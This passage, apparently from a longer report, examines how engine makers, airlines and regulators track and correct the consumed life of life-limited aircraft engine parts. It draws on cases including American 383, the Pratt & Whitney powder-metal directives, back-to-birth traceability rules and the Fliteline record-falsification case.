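NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1990), a second letter, dated 14 December, calls GE's recordkeeping for the disks in the early 1970s deficient. Clerks had apparently entered and transferred much of the data by hand, and GE had not adequately checked its critical parts records for accuracy. The Board was concerned that manufacturers' practices might still be inadequate in 1990, and it asked the FAA for a comprehensive evaluation of how aircraft and engine makers kept and audited their records, including whether they needed to keep them longer.

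The FAA review mentions this recommendation but gives no reply. It lists nine groups that worked on related problems after the accident, such as titanium quality, inspection methods and the containment of engine fragments. One group set up a database of all inclusions, such as hard alpha, found in titanium billets, bars and forgings. The list includes no audit of manufacturers' records, but it is only partial.

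## Limits and counts corrected while the parts were flying

Engine makers have had to correct both the life limits of parts and the counts of consumed life while the parts were in service. Sometimes a batch of metal turns out to be weaker than the engineers assumed. Airlines then need manufacturing records that link each serial number to a batch so they can find the affected parts. At other times the metal is sound, but each landing uses more life than the formula allows for, so the count of consumed life is too low even though every landing was recorded. To correct the count, an operator needs to know what kind of flying the part has done.

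### American 383: a flaw in an ordinary heat

On 28 October 2016, a turbine disk burst in the right engine of an American Airlines Boeing 767 as it accelerated for take-off at Chicago O'Hare. According to the NTSB, a 57-pound piece went through the wing and then the roof of a warehouse more than half a mile away. Debris cut the engine's fuel line and opened a fuel tank, and the right side of the aircraft caught fire. The pilots stopped on the runway and all 170 people got out, one with a serious injury.

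The disk belonged to a GE CF6-80C2 engine and had flown 10,984 cycles of its 15,000-cycle limit. It contained a flaw called a discrete dirty white spot. Nickel alloy for disks is melted three times, and a white spot typically forms during the last melt, when a piece of solid metal falls into the molten pool and the new ingot solidifies around it before it fully melts. The spot is "dirty" if it contains strings of oxide particles. This one measured 0.15 by 0.10 inch (about 3.8 by 2.5 millimetres) and lay beneath the surface near the bore.

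Six cracks grew from the defect. The NTSB counted striations on three of them and estimated that they had been growing for about 3,700 to 5,700 flights, while GE's highest estimate was 7,000. American's mechanics had last inspected the disk in January 2011, 3,057 flights before it burst, so some of the cracks were probably well developed by then. But the mechanics used fluorescent dye and eddy current, as an airworthiness directive required, and those methods find cracks at or near the surface. The NTSB concluded that an ultrasonic inspection would most likely have found the cracks. The engine went back to the shop in 2013, but the turbine rotor was not taken apart.

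The manufacturing records were far better than those for the United 232 disk. They showed that the metal came from master heat FA94, which the mill had made into five ingots, and that the five ingots had become 36 parts. Investigators could account for every one:

| Parts from heat FA94 | Number |
|---|---|
| The disk that burst | 1 |
| In service, in stock, or scrapped but still intact | 8 |
| Already destroyed | 19 |
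| In industrial power generation | 8 |

GE recalled the eight parts in the second row, examined them with a more sensitive ultrasonic method than the mill had used, and found no defects. The eight parts in power generation stayed in place.

According to the original inspection sheets, the mill found something suspicious in four of the five ingots and cut away the metal around it. Only the second ingot, which produced the disk that burst, had a clean sheet. A later study by GE and the mill found voids or cracks in five of six sample white spots. The spot in the burst disk had no voids, so there was little to reflect the signal.

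GE therefore found the right parts by heat number, but this gave little protection. GE compared the production records for FA94 with those of other heats from the same period and found no sign that FA94 was more likely to contain white spots, a rare by-product of the melting process that could turn up in any heat.

GE had to identify a wider group of disks to inspect. Its suppliers' ultrasonic results from the mid-1990s to 2016 showed fewer suspicious signals in metal made from 2000 onwards, because the mills had improved their processes. In June 2017 GE issued a service bulletin for ultrasonic inspection of first- and second-stage turbine disks made before 2000, listed by part and serial number. In September the FAA proposed making the inspections mandatory whenever a shop had the disk out of the engine.

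Neither measure lowered the 15,000-cycle limit. Lowering it would have been a poor remedy for a flaw in the metal, as with the United 232 disk. The date of manufacture was a better guide than the cycle count to which disks needed the inspection. A disk made in 1998 with 3,000 cycles needed it, while one made in 2005 with 12,000 cycles did not.

### Freckles in the LEAP-1A

The life limits fell for some parts of the LEAP-1A, an engine for the Airbus A320neo family. CFM International, which makes the engine, detected freckles in the billets used for some rotating parts. Freckles are small patches where alloying elements concentrated as the ingot froze. After investigating, CFM concluded that some compressor spools, turbine seals and turbine disks might have flaws beneath the surface and a shorter life than it had calculated. The FAA (2022) issued a directive for all LEAP-1A models, covering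 256 engines on US aircraft.

For most of the parts, the directive gave operators 60 days to replace the life-limit pages in the engine manual with pages listing lower limits. American Airlines asked the FAA to give credit to operators that had already adopted issue 8 of the low-pressure turbine pages, but the FAA refused because the lower limits first appeared in issue 9. An airline with a perfect cycle count could still have flown a disk too long if it compared the count with an old page.

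American also asked the FAA to accept any later issue automatically, because CFM kept revising the pages and the directive would otherwise require the airline to use outdated ones. The FAA refused this too, because it could not review pages before they were written. Airlines therefore have to apply for permission to use a newer page. This is inconvenient, but automatic acceptance would have let CFM change the content of a binding order without FAA review.

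After publishing the new pages, CFM found more fourth-stage disks in the low-pressure turbine that needed a lower limit, and the directive lists these by serial number. Disks of the same design share a part number even if they are made from different metal. The FAA expected no US aircraft to need a replacement for one of these disks, which would have cost $148,125 including labour.

A maker can avoid sorting parts by batch if it lowers the limit for all of them. Rolls-Royce Deutschland did this after manufacturing problems with two types of turbine disk in its BR700-710, a business-jet engine. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Rolls-Royce Deutschland Ltd & Co KG* (2010), the company recalculated the safe life of all the engine's high-pressure turbine disks, and the approved limits had to come down. This works even if the batch records are poor, but it reduces the value of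 sound disks.

### Pratt & Whitney's powder metal

The largest recent correction concerns parts that Pratt & Whitney made from nickel powder for its PW1100G engine, which powers the A320neo family. In 2022 the FAA ordered ultrasonic inspections of some turbine disks because of flaws in the powder metal. Then a compressor rotor failed in a PW1127GA-JM, one version of the engine, and the crew had to abort a take-off. Pratt & Whitney attributed the failure to a similar flaw and concluded that all the powder-metal parts from certain production campaigns could fail much earlier than it had calculated.

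The FAA's orders widened as the analysis went on:

| Took effect | Parts affected | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Certain turbine disks | Ultrasonic inspection |
| August 2023 | Turbine disks on a list of serial numbers | Ultrasonic inspection within 30 days |
| April 2024 | Turbine disks, two compressor rotors and a compressor hub | Further inspections and early replacement |

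The 2024 directive, published in the Federal Register, replaced the other two. It set a limit of 7,000 cycles for most of the affected parts in lower-thrust versions of the engine and 5,000 in higher-thrust ones. Some older turbine disks had to come out sooner, within 3,800 or 2,800 cycles of their last ultrasonic inspection. If a part was already past its new limit, the airline had 100 flights to remove it, or about a month of normal operation. Vietnam Airlines argued that a part 200 cycles over the limit should get more time than one 1,000 cycles over, but the FAA gave both 100 flights.

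The FAA's first proposed correction, published on 12 December 2023, contained an error that would have left some turbine disks in service for significantly too long. Pratt & Whitney reported the mistake, and the FAA withdrew the proposal and published a new one 16 days later.

The directive covers parts made from powder produced between 1 November 2015 and 1 September 2021. An owner can show that a part falls outside those dates by finding its serial number on a list that Pratt & Whitney maintains, or by using original manufacturing records that show when the powder was produced. Otherwise, the directive treats the part as affected.

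Under this rule, a sound disk may have to retire at 5,000 cycles because nobody can show when a factory made its powder. That is hard on the owner but sensible, because the opposite rule would let a weak disk keep flying whenever its records were incomplete. The cycle count can't be used to decide whether a part belongs to the affected group, only to work out how soon an affected part must be removed.

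The FAA added the exemption to the final rule after eleven commenters on the proposal, including Pratt & Whitney and several airlines, asked for it. Pratt & Whitney put more serial numbers on its list between the end of the comment period and the final rule. Hong Kong Express expected the list to grow every quarter and asked the FAA to accept future versions in advance. As with the LEAP-1A, the FAA would accept only versions it had read, so an owner whose part is added later has to apply for an exemption.

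The FAA counted 430 affected engines on US aircraft and estimated that 408 of them would need a new seventh-stage compressor rotor, the type that had failed. Its estimates for labour and parts across the US fleet add up to about $152 million. A companion order, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Pratt & Whitney Turbofan Engines*, required similar inspections and early replacements for the PW1500G and PW1900G, which power smaller airliners.

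The same rotor failure was still leading to new FAA orders in 2026, now for much older engine designs. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Pratt & Whitney Engines* (2026) requires repeated ultrasonic inspections of certain turbine disks and hubs in the PW2037, the PW2040 and their military version, the F117. Another FAA order requires the same for compressor and turbine parts in the PW4074 to PW4090 series, which powers some Boeing 777s. In August, BNN Bloomberg's *Airlines get grounded jets flying again, but engine bills linger* (2026) reported that airlines were returning grounded jets to service but finding it harder to reduce the bills from a years-long engine crisis.

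Knowing a part's batch was not always enough to work out its new limit. Sometimes an airline could keep a part longer only if it also knew how the part had flown. Some parts had flown in both lower- and higher-thrust engines. Lufthansa Group pointed out that without a formula for mixed use, airlines might have to treat a part that had ever run at the higher thrust as if it had always done so. The FAA added the formula. JetBlue wanted extra cycles because its engines used a gentler climb setting that reduced stress. The FAA did not grant them in the directive, but said that an operator could apply for them with data showing that the setting was safe enough.

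### Flights that cost more than one cycle

A review of operational data showed that some Rolls-Royce RB211-535E4 engines, a type used on the Boeing 757, had flown a more severe profile than the one used to set their life limits, according to the Department of Transportation. The resulting 2016 directive required operators to recalculate the cyclic life of certain rotating parts and remove any that had exceeded their limits.

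When flights damage a part more than its life limit assumed, an engineer can correct either the count or the limit. Suppose a severe flight does 25% more damage than the assumed one, and a disk's limit is 20,000 cycles. The operator can count each severe flight as 1.25 cycles, or keep counting each flight as one cycle and lower the limit to 16,000. If every flight was severe, the operator would retire the disk on the same day under either method. If only some were, the lower limit would retire the disk too early, so it is better to count each flight according to its severity.

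The BR700-710 needed this kind of correction twice. The first was for touch-and-goes in pilot training, where the pilot lands and takes off again without stopping, and overshoots, where the pilot breaks off the approach and climbs away. Both take the engine back to high power without a shutdown in between. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Rolls-Royce Deutschland Ltd & Co KG* (2011) explains that Rolls-Royce Deutschland analysed service data and found that these manoeuvres affected the cycle count more than it had anticipated. The method for counting them therefore had to change.

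The second case came from the aircraft's electronics. An autothrottle adjusts engine power to hold the speed the pilot has selected. Flight data from some Bombardier business jets with Rockwell Collins avionics showed the rotor speed oscillating significantly in cruise, when it should be nearly steady. Analysis showed that this affected the service life of the disks and other rotating parts.

The stress from spinning rises with the square of rotor speed, so a swing between 90% and 95% of full speed changes that stress by about 9% of its maximum (0.95² − 0.90² ≈ 0.09). One such swing does little harm compared with a take-off, but many on every flight can add up, and a counter that adds one per landing does not record them.

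The FAA (2021) issued a directive covering 284 engines on US aircraft. It gave operators 90 days to recalculate the consumed and remaining life of each affected part. After that, they had to repeat the calculation for every flight while the engine was on an aircraft without a specified software update.

It also covered any engine that had flown on one of these aircraft at any time after 1 January 2017. Updating the software stops the extra wear, but the wear already done remains, even if the engine moves to another aircraft. The operator therefore has to know which aircraft the engine has been on and when. This information is in the on-off log and can't be worked out from the engine's total cycles.

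Rolls-Royce Deutschland published its first instructions for the recalculation in January 2017. The European regulator made them mandatory in December 2018, and the FAA's order took effect three years after that. A US operator that waited for the order could have had to redo the calculation for almost five years of flights.

A formula can also be wrong from the start. The manual for the M601, a small turboprop engine made by GE Aviation Czech, uses a formula to convert the engine's flying into equivalent flight cycles. In 2021 the company found errors in that formula and in some of the manual's part numbers. It also found that some engines contained a compressor case that had no life limit in the manual, so an operator who followed the manual exactly would never have retired it.

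The response was much faster than for the BR700-710. The company's bulletin and an emergency order from the European regulator both came out on 7 May. The FAA (2021) skipped the usual public comment period and, from 30 June, gave operators one flight to recalculate the consumed life of the critical parts. On some models, a part already past its limit had to come out within that flight. The compressor case received a limit of 11,000 equivalent cycles, and operators had to replace it within 350 flight hours even if it had not reached that limit. Only nine engines on US aircraft were affected.

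Much less is public about what went wrong with the Makila, a Safran helicopter engine. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Safran Helicopter Engines, S.A* (2024), a proposal based on a European order of December 2023, states that the accumulated life of certain critical parts had been underestimated. It does not explain the cause or how the error was found. The proposal would require operators to recalculate the service life of the affected parts, which include compressor wheels and turbine disks, and replace any with no life left. No US helicopter had one of these engines.

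The FAA estimated that recalculation would take one hour per engine for the M601 parts, two hours for the Makila and 20 for the BR700-710. It does not break these figures down, but the BR700-710 calculation may have taken longer because someone had to go through individual flights.

### Keeping a total and keeping a history

All of these recalculations need information that a running total throws away. An illustrative example shows why. Suppose a maker charges one cycle for a full flight and 0.2 for a touch-and-go, then discovers that a touch-and-go really uses 0.5. Two disks have the same total on their status sheets:

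| | Disk A | Disk B |
|---|---|---|
| Full flights | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| Touch-and-goes | 0 | 5,000 |
| Total under the old formula | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Total under the new formula | 6,000 | 7,500 |

If the limit is 7,000 cycles, disk A has 1,000 left and disk B should have been retired 500 cycles ago. An owner who kept only the figure of 6,000 cannot tell which disk is which. That figure could come entirely from full flights, or almost entirely from 30,000 touch-and-goes, which would now count as 15,000 cycles. Since the true total for either disk could be anywhere between 6,000 and 15,000, the owner would have to scrap both to be safe.

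The same point holds for any formula. Let *x* describe one flight, and let *f*(*x*) be the life that flight uses under the old formula. The stored total is the sum of *f*(*x*) over all the part's flights. The corrected total is the sum of *g*(*x*), where *g* is the new formula. The owner can calculate the second sum from the first only in special cases, such as when *g* is always the same multiple of *f*. If the maker had underestimated the life used on every flight by 10%, the owner could scale up the old total. But if the error affected some flights more than others, the owner needs to know what the flights were.

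A full record of every flight is not always necessary. If disk B's owner had kept separate counts of full flights and touch-and-goes, those would have been enough to apply the new formula. Separate counters for each thrust rating work the same way. Such counters take little work to keep, but they only help with distinctions that somebody thought of in advance. Nobody is likely to have counted flights with an oscillating autothrottle before anyone knew about the oscillation.

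A log with dates and aircraft registrations can help with problems that nobody foresaw, because an operator can use it to look up other facts later. If the log shows that an engine was on a particular aircraft between two dates, the operator can find the autothrottle software version in that aircraft's records, even if the log doesn't mention it. Similarly, a birth document that identifies a powder-metal part lets the owner ask when the factory made the powder, even if no one considered the date important at the time.

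Some corrections need more detail than a log contains, such as how fast the rotor turned during each cruise. An aircraft records this data but may not keep it for long. The flight data recorder on American 383 held about 56 hours, while the engine had run for 19,139 hours since the last inspection of its disk. An operator that may need such data years later has to copy it off the aircraft regularly and keep it with the part's other records.

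## Phoenix Heliparts: how much history must be proved

In May 2009 Sarah MacLeod, a lawyer for the helicopter company Phoenix Heliparts, wrote to the Federal Aviation Administration. She was concerned that the agency's field office in Scottsdale, Arizona, was demanding back-to-birth records for life-limited parts when the regulations did not require them. Her client's problem is common in the used parts trade, where an owner may have a sound figure for a part's total use but not every document behind it, and needs to know whether the figure is enough to keep the part flying.

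The FAA's lawyers replied in July. In FAA's *Determining Life Status of Life-Limited Parts* (2009), they agreed that no rule, including section 43.10, requires back-to-birth records to establish a part's life status. MacLeod had asked about section 43.10, the rule on removed parts that the agency adopted in FAA's *Safe Disposition of Life Limited Aircraft Parts* (2002).

Phoenix's win was limited. The Scottsdale staff told the lawyers that they asked for records going back to a part's origin only when nothing else could show its status. The lawyers did not say whether Phoenix's own records were good enough, and left that for the company and the Scottsdale office to decide.

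### The test from 1992

Section 91.417 of Title 14 requires aircraft owners and operators to keep records of the "current status of life-limited parts" in the airframe, engines, propellers, rotors and other equipment. Section 121.380 places a similar duty on airlines. Neither section specifies how far back the evidence must go.

The FAA had dealt with that question in a 1992 letter to Senator Howell Heflin, and its lawyers repeated two paragraphs of it for Phoenix. An operator needs a recordkeeping system that substantiates the time a part has accumulated, and must be able to show that the system's data are good enough to explain how the operator determined the part's current status. The records must show "with a sufficient degree of certainty that the time elapsed is correct". The operator needs an audit trail back to the part's origin only if its records are too incomplete to determine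 the time accurately. The FAA expected requests for such a trail to be "the exception rather than the norm".

The test might work as follows. Suppose a company buys a helicopter part with a limit of 10,000 hours. The seller's signed record gives 4,000 hours, and the company's own logs add 1,200. If both figures come from reliable systems, the part has 5,200 hours of use and nobody needs the first owner's logs. But if the company then finds an older sheet, dated before the sale, that gives 4,600 hours, one of the two pre-sale figures must be wrong, and the company may have to check the original logs to find out which.

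The test leaves a lot to the inspector's judgement. The FAA letter refers twice to a "sufficient" degree of certainty and once to a "high" degree, but gives no figure for either. A figure would be hard to set, because nobody knows how likely a clerk was to have copied a number correctly 20 years ago. Still, a cautious inspector could find many files incomplete under this wording without departing from the FAA's position.

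Parts dealers were still having the same argument ten years later. The Aviation Suppliers Association's *Back-to-Birth Traceability is STILL NOT a Legal Requirement* (2019), a bulletin for parts distributors, counts at least three FAA legal opinions on the subject between 1992 and 2009. It also argues from the Paperwork Reduction Act, under which a US agency can't penalise anyone for failing to keep a record unless the Office of Management and Budget has approved the requirement and given it a control number. Back-to-birth traceability has never had one. This supports the view that there is no separate duty to keep back-to-birth records, but it doesn't help an operator who can't show a part's current status, which the regulations do require.

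### What European rules require

EASA, the European regulator, says in *Is there any European requirement to maintain the back-to-birth traceability* that its regulations do not use the term "back to birth", but they do require a log card for each life-limited part. The owner must keep the log card, but can discard the detailed records of a maintenance job once somebody has repeated work of the same scope and at least 36 months have passed.

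The log contains most of a full history. According to IATA, the European guidance calls for it to record the date each time the part enters or leaves service and the life accumulated by then. It must also give the engine's type and thrust rating if these affect the limit. IATA concludes that a disk whose life depends on the engine will need records of all its earlier installations so the owner can add up the life used at each thrust rating.

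The main difference between the European rule and market practice is therefore the evidence behind each line of the log:

| Who is asking | What they want | How far back |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | Records that establish the part's total use | To the origin only if later records can't establish the total |
| EASA | Current status and a log of installations and removals | Every installation, if the limit depends on the engine |
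| Typical buyer | The log, plus signed documents from each operator and repair shop | To manufacture |

Under European guidance, an operator must replace a part if there is no satisfactory evidence of how much life it has used.

### Why buyers ask for more

In slides for a July webinar, IATA (2020) noted that life-limited parts make up most of an engine's value and blamed "an apparent lack of trust" for the extra demands. IATA's guidance from the same year explains what each party has to gain or lose.

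Airlines want to spend less on parts. An engine may need a disk that lasts only until its next planned shop visit, and a used one costs less than a new one. But many airlines lease their engines, so the lessor has to accept the disk too. Lessors want to move an engine to the next customer quickly and sell it for a good price later, so they prefer parts whose papers no one will question. Engine makers lose sales of new parts to used ones, and IATA suggested that this was why they had been critical of the used parts market. Traders profit from the difference between buying and selling prices. Repair shops mostly follow their customers' wishes, although a shop that maintains engines for a fixed price per flying hour also has to consider its own costs.

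IATA complains that companies often demand more documentation when they buy a part than when they sell one. It says that once some buyers insist on a new document, others become reluctant to accept a part without it, because the part may be harder to resell. The document then becomes standard, even if it never had an obvious purpose. Owners of older parts often can't obtain it, because nobody was producing it when those parts were in service.

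This explanation is convincing because it holds even if everyone acts sensibly. A lessor may know that a missing statement doesn't affect safety and still refuse the disk because the next buyer might ask for the statement.

The committee that revised the guidance toned this part down. The Aviation Suppliers Association's 2025 slides compare the two versions. The revised draft replaces the traders' aim of buying low and selling high with supporting their customers' needs. It also drops the lessors' preference for parts without paperwork problems and the remarks about makers' lost revenue. The original wording was blunter, but it better explained why the files keep growing.

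IATA's second edition, published in 2026, also covers time-controlled components, which go to a workshop at fixed intervals instead of being scrapped at a limit. In *Aviation Supply Chain*, IATA still objects to "non-value-added practices in record-keeping", particularly when aircraft change hands, and lists lease returns among the areas where it wants simpler standards. For landing gear, SAE International's *Component Traceability Requirements for Life-Limited Parts* (2024) offers a common definition of back-to-birth traceability and a single method for tracking cycles, hours and calendar time.

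### Which documents help to prove the count

The 2020 guidance from IATA asks for documents at three points in a part's life:

| Event | Documents | What they help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Papers for the new aircraft, engine or module that list the part, or the part's own release certificate | The part started with no use |
| Change of operator | Status sheet, operational history, incident and accident clearance statement | How much the operator used the part, and in which engines |
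| Shop visit | Status sheets on arrival and departure, release certificate for any work on the part | Whether the part stayed in the engine, and whether the shop changed it |

For a shop visit, IATA wants one status sheet from the operator and then another from the shop, even if nobody touched the part. IATA also says a birth document doesn't have to name the first owner, since an engine may have no customer when the factory finishes it, and an airline doesn't have to produce a status sheet each time it moves an engine between its own aircraft. The documents for one event can have different dates as long as the engine has not run in the meantime. For example, an airline can remove an engine on one day, certify its history five days later and sign the status sheet two days after that.

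Some of the contested statements are fairly recent. According to the Aviation Suppliers Association, buyers began asking around 1998 for statements that an engine had not been in an incident, and the current clearance statement dates from 2014. Statements that an engine had not operated while in storage became common during the COVID-19 pandemic, when airlines parked much of their fleets.

The Aviation Suppliers Association's *Navigating Documentation Challenges in Aviation Technical Records*, slides for a draft industry paper, recommends asking where each documentation demand comes from before accepting or rejecting a record. It may come from a regulation, a contract, a commercial expectation or a company's own procedure. This would stop a buyer from presenting a commercial preference as a safety defect. It also helps to ask what mistake the document could reveal. An old status sheet might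 show that a disk had 600 more cycles than its present owner thinks, whereas a clearance statement may add to the resale price but can't reveal that kind of error.

### What a history can catch

Buyers had better reasons for their original demands. According to IATA, they began asking for documents to back up the stated total after cases of calculation errors and parts of doubtful origin.

IATA's guidance contains a good example of such an error, apparently by accident. It includes a sample operational history to show airlines how to lay one out. These are the last five entries:

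| Date | Event | Engine hours | Engine cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 January 2016 | Installed | 7,500 | 3,000 |
| 30 June 2016 | Removed | 12,500 | 3,750 |
| 31 August 2016 | Shop visit | 12,500 | 3,750 |
| 2 September 2016 | Installed | 12,500 | 3,000 |
| 31 October 2016 | Removed | 13,000 | 3,200 |

The cycle count drops by 750 between the shop visit and the next installation. The engine flew 200 more cycles after that installation, so the last figure should be 3,950. Anyone who took 3,200 as the age of the engine's original disks would undercount their use by 750 cycles. The hours are also wrong, because the engine supposedly ran for 5,000 hours between 3 January and 30 June, a period of only about 4,300 hours.

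In this invented example, a status sheet that gave only 13,000 hours and 3,200 cycles would look normal. A reader can find the mistakes only because the history also includes the dates and the earlier readings.

However, ten status sheets that agree are only one piece of evidence if each operator copied the total from the previous operator's sheet. The Aviation Suppliers Association slides list using summaries in place of source records as a common failure, along with mistakes in copying hours and cycles by hand. An aircraft's flight log is better evidence than another status sheet because the airline compiled it separately.

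In its 2019 bulletin, the Aviation Suppliers Association argues that insisting on a full history is a poor defence against counterfeits, since false papers are much easier to make than false parts. A long history gives a forger more details to get right, but this helps only if the buyer checks them with the airlines and shops named in the file. The argument is fair for forgery but applies much less to honest mistakes, which a buyer can often find by comparing dates and totals. The bulletin was aimed mainly at people who wanted full histories for cheap expendable parts, and the association accepts that full histories are normal commercial practice for life-limited parts.

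A history is also useful when the total is correct, because the maker may later change how it counts cycles, as happened with the BR700-710. The FAA's minimum is enough to decide whether a part may fly now, but may not be enough to correct its count later.

### Ferry flights, bankruptcies and late corrections

A ferry flight between storage sites uses one cycle of a disk's limit of perhaps 15,000. But if the last airline's status sheet ends at 8,000 cycles and the next airline's begins at 8,002, a reader can't tell whether the difference is two ferry flights or a copying error. IATA asks for a log of the flights with their hours, cycles and thrust rating, signed by whoever was responsible for the aircraft's airworthiness. The next operator or repair shop then includes the flights in its own updated records.

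A bankruptcy is harder because a lessor may repossess an aircraft when the airline has no staff left to sign anything. IATA would accept records certified by a court administrator or an engineering company, with a letter from the owner explaining the situation. This is practical, but the owner hires the engineering company and benefits from a clean file. The company can compile the logs the airline left behind, but it doesn't know firsthand whether the airline logged every flight. The buyer should therefore compare the total with records held elsewhere, such as the readings from the engine's last shop visit.

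Sometimes a shop enters the wrong cycle count for an engine and nobody notices until months after the job is finished. IATA prefers that the shop reissue the record. If the shop can't, it should write a letter explaining the error and correct the figure by hand on the document, so that nobody uses the wrong number again. If the company that made the mistake has closed or refuses to help, the current operator, owner or repair shop may write the letter instead, but must explain how it discovered the error and attach evidence.

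The Aviation Suppliers Association recommends that a correction include similar information and be approved by the appropriate party. It warns that a pattern of corrections may indicate a deeper problem with the records. It also advises companies to review files before a shop releases the part or an airline returns it, while the people who made the records can still fix them.

IATA wants corrections to electronic files appended, with a date and the signature of the person responsible. It suggests keeping the file where operators and owners can add information but not change what is already there. Suppose a shop records an engine at 8,450 cycles when the true figure is 8,540. The shop moves one of the engine's disks to another engine, an airline sells that engine, and two later status sheets give the disk 90 cycles too few.

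If the shop replaced 8,450 with 8,540, its file would be right, but it would no longer agree with the buyer's sheets and nobody could see why. An appended correction keeps the old figure next to the new one. The buyer can then find the totals that relied on 8,450 and add 90 to each.

### A gap of 14 months

The guidance is less useful when a part's usage records are missing altogether. An illustrative example shows what an owner could still work out.

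A disk has a limit of 15,000 cycles. Its records show 9,200 cycles at the start of a 14-month gap and another 2,100 since the gap ended. The engine's records for those months are lost, but the airline's surviving aircraft logs show that only one aircraft could have carried the disk during that time, and that this aircraft flew 1,900 cycles. The disk may have spent some of the gap in a repair shop, so its exact use is unknown, but it flew at most 1,900 cycles in those months.

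The disk's total is therefore between 11,300 and 13,200 cycles. The owner can assume the higher figure and retire the disk after 1,800 more cycles. This may waste up to 1,900 good cycles, but scrapping the disk immediately would waste more.

The calculation depends on knowing where the disk was. If it might have been on any aircraft in a short-haul fleet, the owner would have to assume the heaviest use possible, perhaps ten flights a day for 425 days. The way the maker counts cycles matters too. For some turbine disks, each flight costs 1.5 cycles:

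| What the owner knows about the gap | Most the disk can have used | Cycles certainly left |
|---|---|---|
| One possible aircraft, 1 cycle per flight | 1,900 | 1,800 |
| One possible aircraft, 1.5 cycles per flight | 2,850 | 850 |
| Any aircraft in the fleet, 1 cycle per flight | 4,250 | None |

If the limit also depends on thrust, the owner has to assume the most damaging rating at which the disk could have flown.

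The arithmetic is sound, but none of the FAA's letters, EASA's answer or IATA's guidance endorses this method for a life-limited part. A draft FAA advisory circular for aircraft outside airline service, *Part 91 Maintenance and Inspection Records*, accepts something similar for an aircraft's total time. Owners may use a meter that overstates flying time, as long as they don't exceed any limit or inspection interval. If the records are lost and a search fails to recover the total, the owner may give a best estimate in a notarised statement.

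The draft is stricter about life-limited parts. When an item's early records are unavailable, it allows some substitutes for the total time, but for a part's life status it accepts "only the actual records". The owner of the disk could reply that the aircraft's log is an actual record, and that 1,900 is a maximum, not an estimate. This argument seems reasonable, since the rule is meant to stop parts from flying past their limits. But the 1992 test is whether the elapsed time is correct, and 13,200 may well be too high. The owner would need the regulator's agreement before relying on that figure.

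The FAA has accepted the same kind of reasoning about a part's origin. Under its directive on Pratt & Whitney's powder-metal parts, an owner who can't show when a factory made the powder must treat the part as one of the weak ones. The on-off log includes the host aircraft's cycles, so the figures needed for the calculation should be in many files. But IATA's list of special cases has no entry for a gap like this one.

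Even with the regulator's agreement, the owner might not find a buyer. *Enabling Circularity Aerospace Maintenance Ecosystem*, a 2026 engineering paper, reports that any gap in the back-to-birth record makes an otherwise serviceable part unusable and leads to early scrapping. The paper proposes using generative AI to reconstruct histories from old maintenance records in many formats. Such a system might find the aircraft log that limits the gap to 1,900 cycles, but it could not recover flights that nobody recorded. Filling the gap with a likely figure would be less safe than counting all 1,900 cycles against the disk's life limit.

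## Spent parts that can return to service

A disk that has reached its life limit usually looks the same as one with thousands of flights left, because very few disks have even a small crack by then. The only ways to keep it out of an engine are to destroy it or to record its cycles accurately.

Disks quickly become more dangerous after they pass their limit. Suppose one design has a limit of 15,000 cycles, at which one disk in 740 has a crack, and half the disks would crack by about 42,000. If the logarithms of the disks' lives follow a normal curve, about one disk in 66 would have a crack by 20,000 cycles and one in six by 30,000. Most overused disks would still fly without trouble, so the owner of one might never learn that its record was wrong.

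### Fliteline Maintenance

On 14 May 1992 an Ayres S2R-600, a single-engine agricultural aircraft, crashed on take-off, killing its pilot. Fliteline Maintenance, owned by Eugene Shanks, had maintained the aircraft's modified turboprop engine. Appeals judge Fortunato Benavides (1996) recounts in *Fliteline Maintenance v. Hinson* that the FAA found the engine was neither approved for that aircraft nor properly installed. The agency then looked at other engines that Shanks and his company had worked on.

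It found that Shanks had falsified the records of certain life-limited turbine parts to show more remaining life than they had. He had also falsified engine logbooks to show that the engines complied with airworthiness directives. Some engines contained unapproved parts, and some had been modified without approved data. Shanks pleaded guilty to two counts of making false statements in a matter under the FAA's jurisdiction.

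If a disk with a limit of 15,000 cycles has flown 14,500 but its status sheet lists 9,500, it appears to have 5,500 cycles left when it has only 500. An airline that trusts the sheet and retires the disk when the recorded count reaches 15,000 will retire it after 20,000 actual cycles.

The opinion does not explain how investigators recognised the false counts. They seem to have found the counts only because the crash drew attention to the company. The court left open whether Fliteline's work on the engine had caused the crash. If Shanks had put approved engines into the right aircraft, the false counts might have gone undetected for much longer.

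The FAA suspected that Shanks, his company and Carl Ramirez had worked on at least 500 engines. Fliteline's records did not identify all of them, so the FAA's directive told operators of certain AlliedSignal turboprop and turboshaft engines to search their own records for work by any of the three. Operators that found such work had to verify that the life-limited parts had not been in service longer than the records showed, and to inspect the affected parts. The directive took effect on 5 September 1995, more than three years after the crash.

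To detect a falsified total, an operator needs a figure from outside the logbook, such as a status sheet from before the engine went to Fliteline or a previous owner's flight logs. This is a good reason to keep more history than the FAA's 1992 test requires, because a dishonest shop's record system may look sound until somebody compares it with another company's records.

Fliteline, Shanks and Ramirez asked the Fifth Circuit to overturn the directive. They argued that the FAA had run a flawed investigation, had not traced any product failure to them, and was overreacting to an ordinary maintenance issue. They also said the agency had ignored their late comments and broken a settlement agreement. On 14 March 1996 the court rejected all of these arguments. Benavides wrote that the evidence "overwhelmingly supports" the directive whether or not the modifications caused the crash, and that the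 settlement did not limit the FAA's power to issue it.

The court reviewed only whether the agency's decision was arbitrary or lacked substantial evidence. Still, it was right not to require a part failure, because a regulator that had to wait for a failure could not enforce a limit meant to prevent one.

### Why Congress passed a law on removed parts

There were other cases besides Fliteline. The FAA (2002) reported finding parts past their limits on aircraft, both in accident investigations and in routine surveillance. Installing such a part was already illegal, but no rule required a record for a removed part that nobody planned to reuse. A company that did plan to reuse a part would record its cycles on removal, because the next installer would need them. Otherwise, a shop might cut the part up, turn it into a training aid, or throw it in a bin and later sell it as scrap metal. The FAA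 had seen parts sent for scrap end up on aircraft again.

On 5 April 2000, Congress ordered the FAA to write a rule for the safe disposition of life-limited parts removed from aircraft. The order is in section 44725 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Life-limited aircraft parts*. It gave the FAA 180 days to publish a proposal, and the agency did so on the last day. The final rule, section 43.10 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, applies to parts removed after 15 April 2002.

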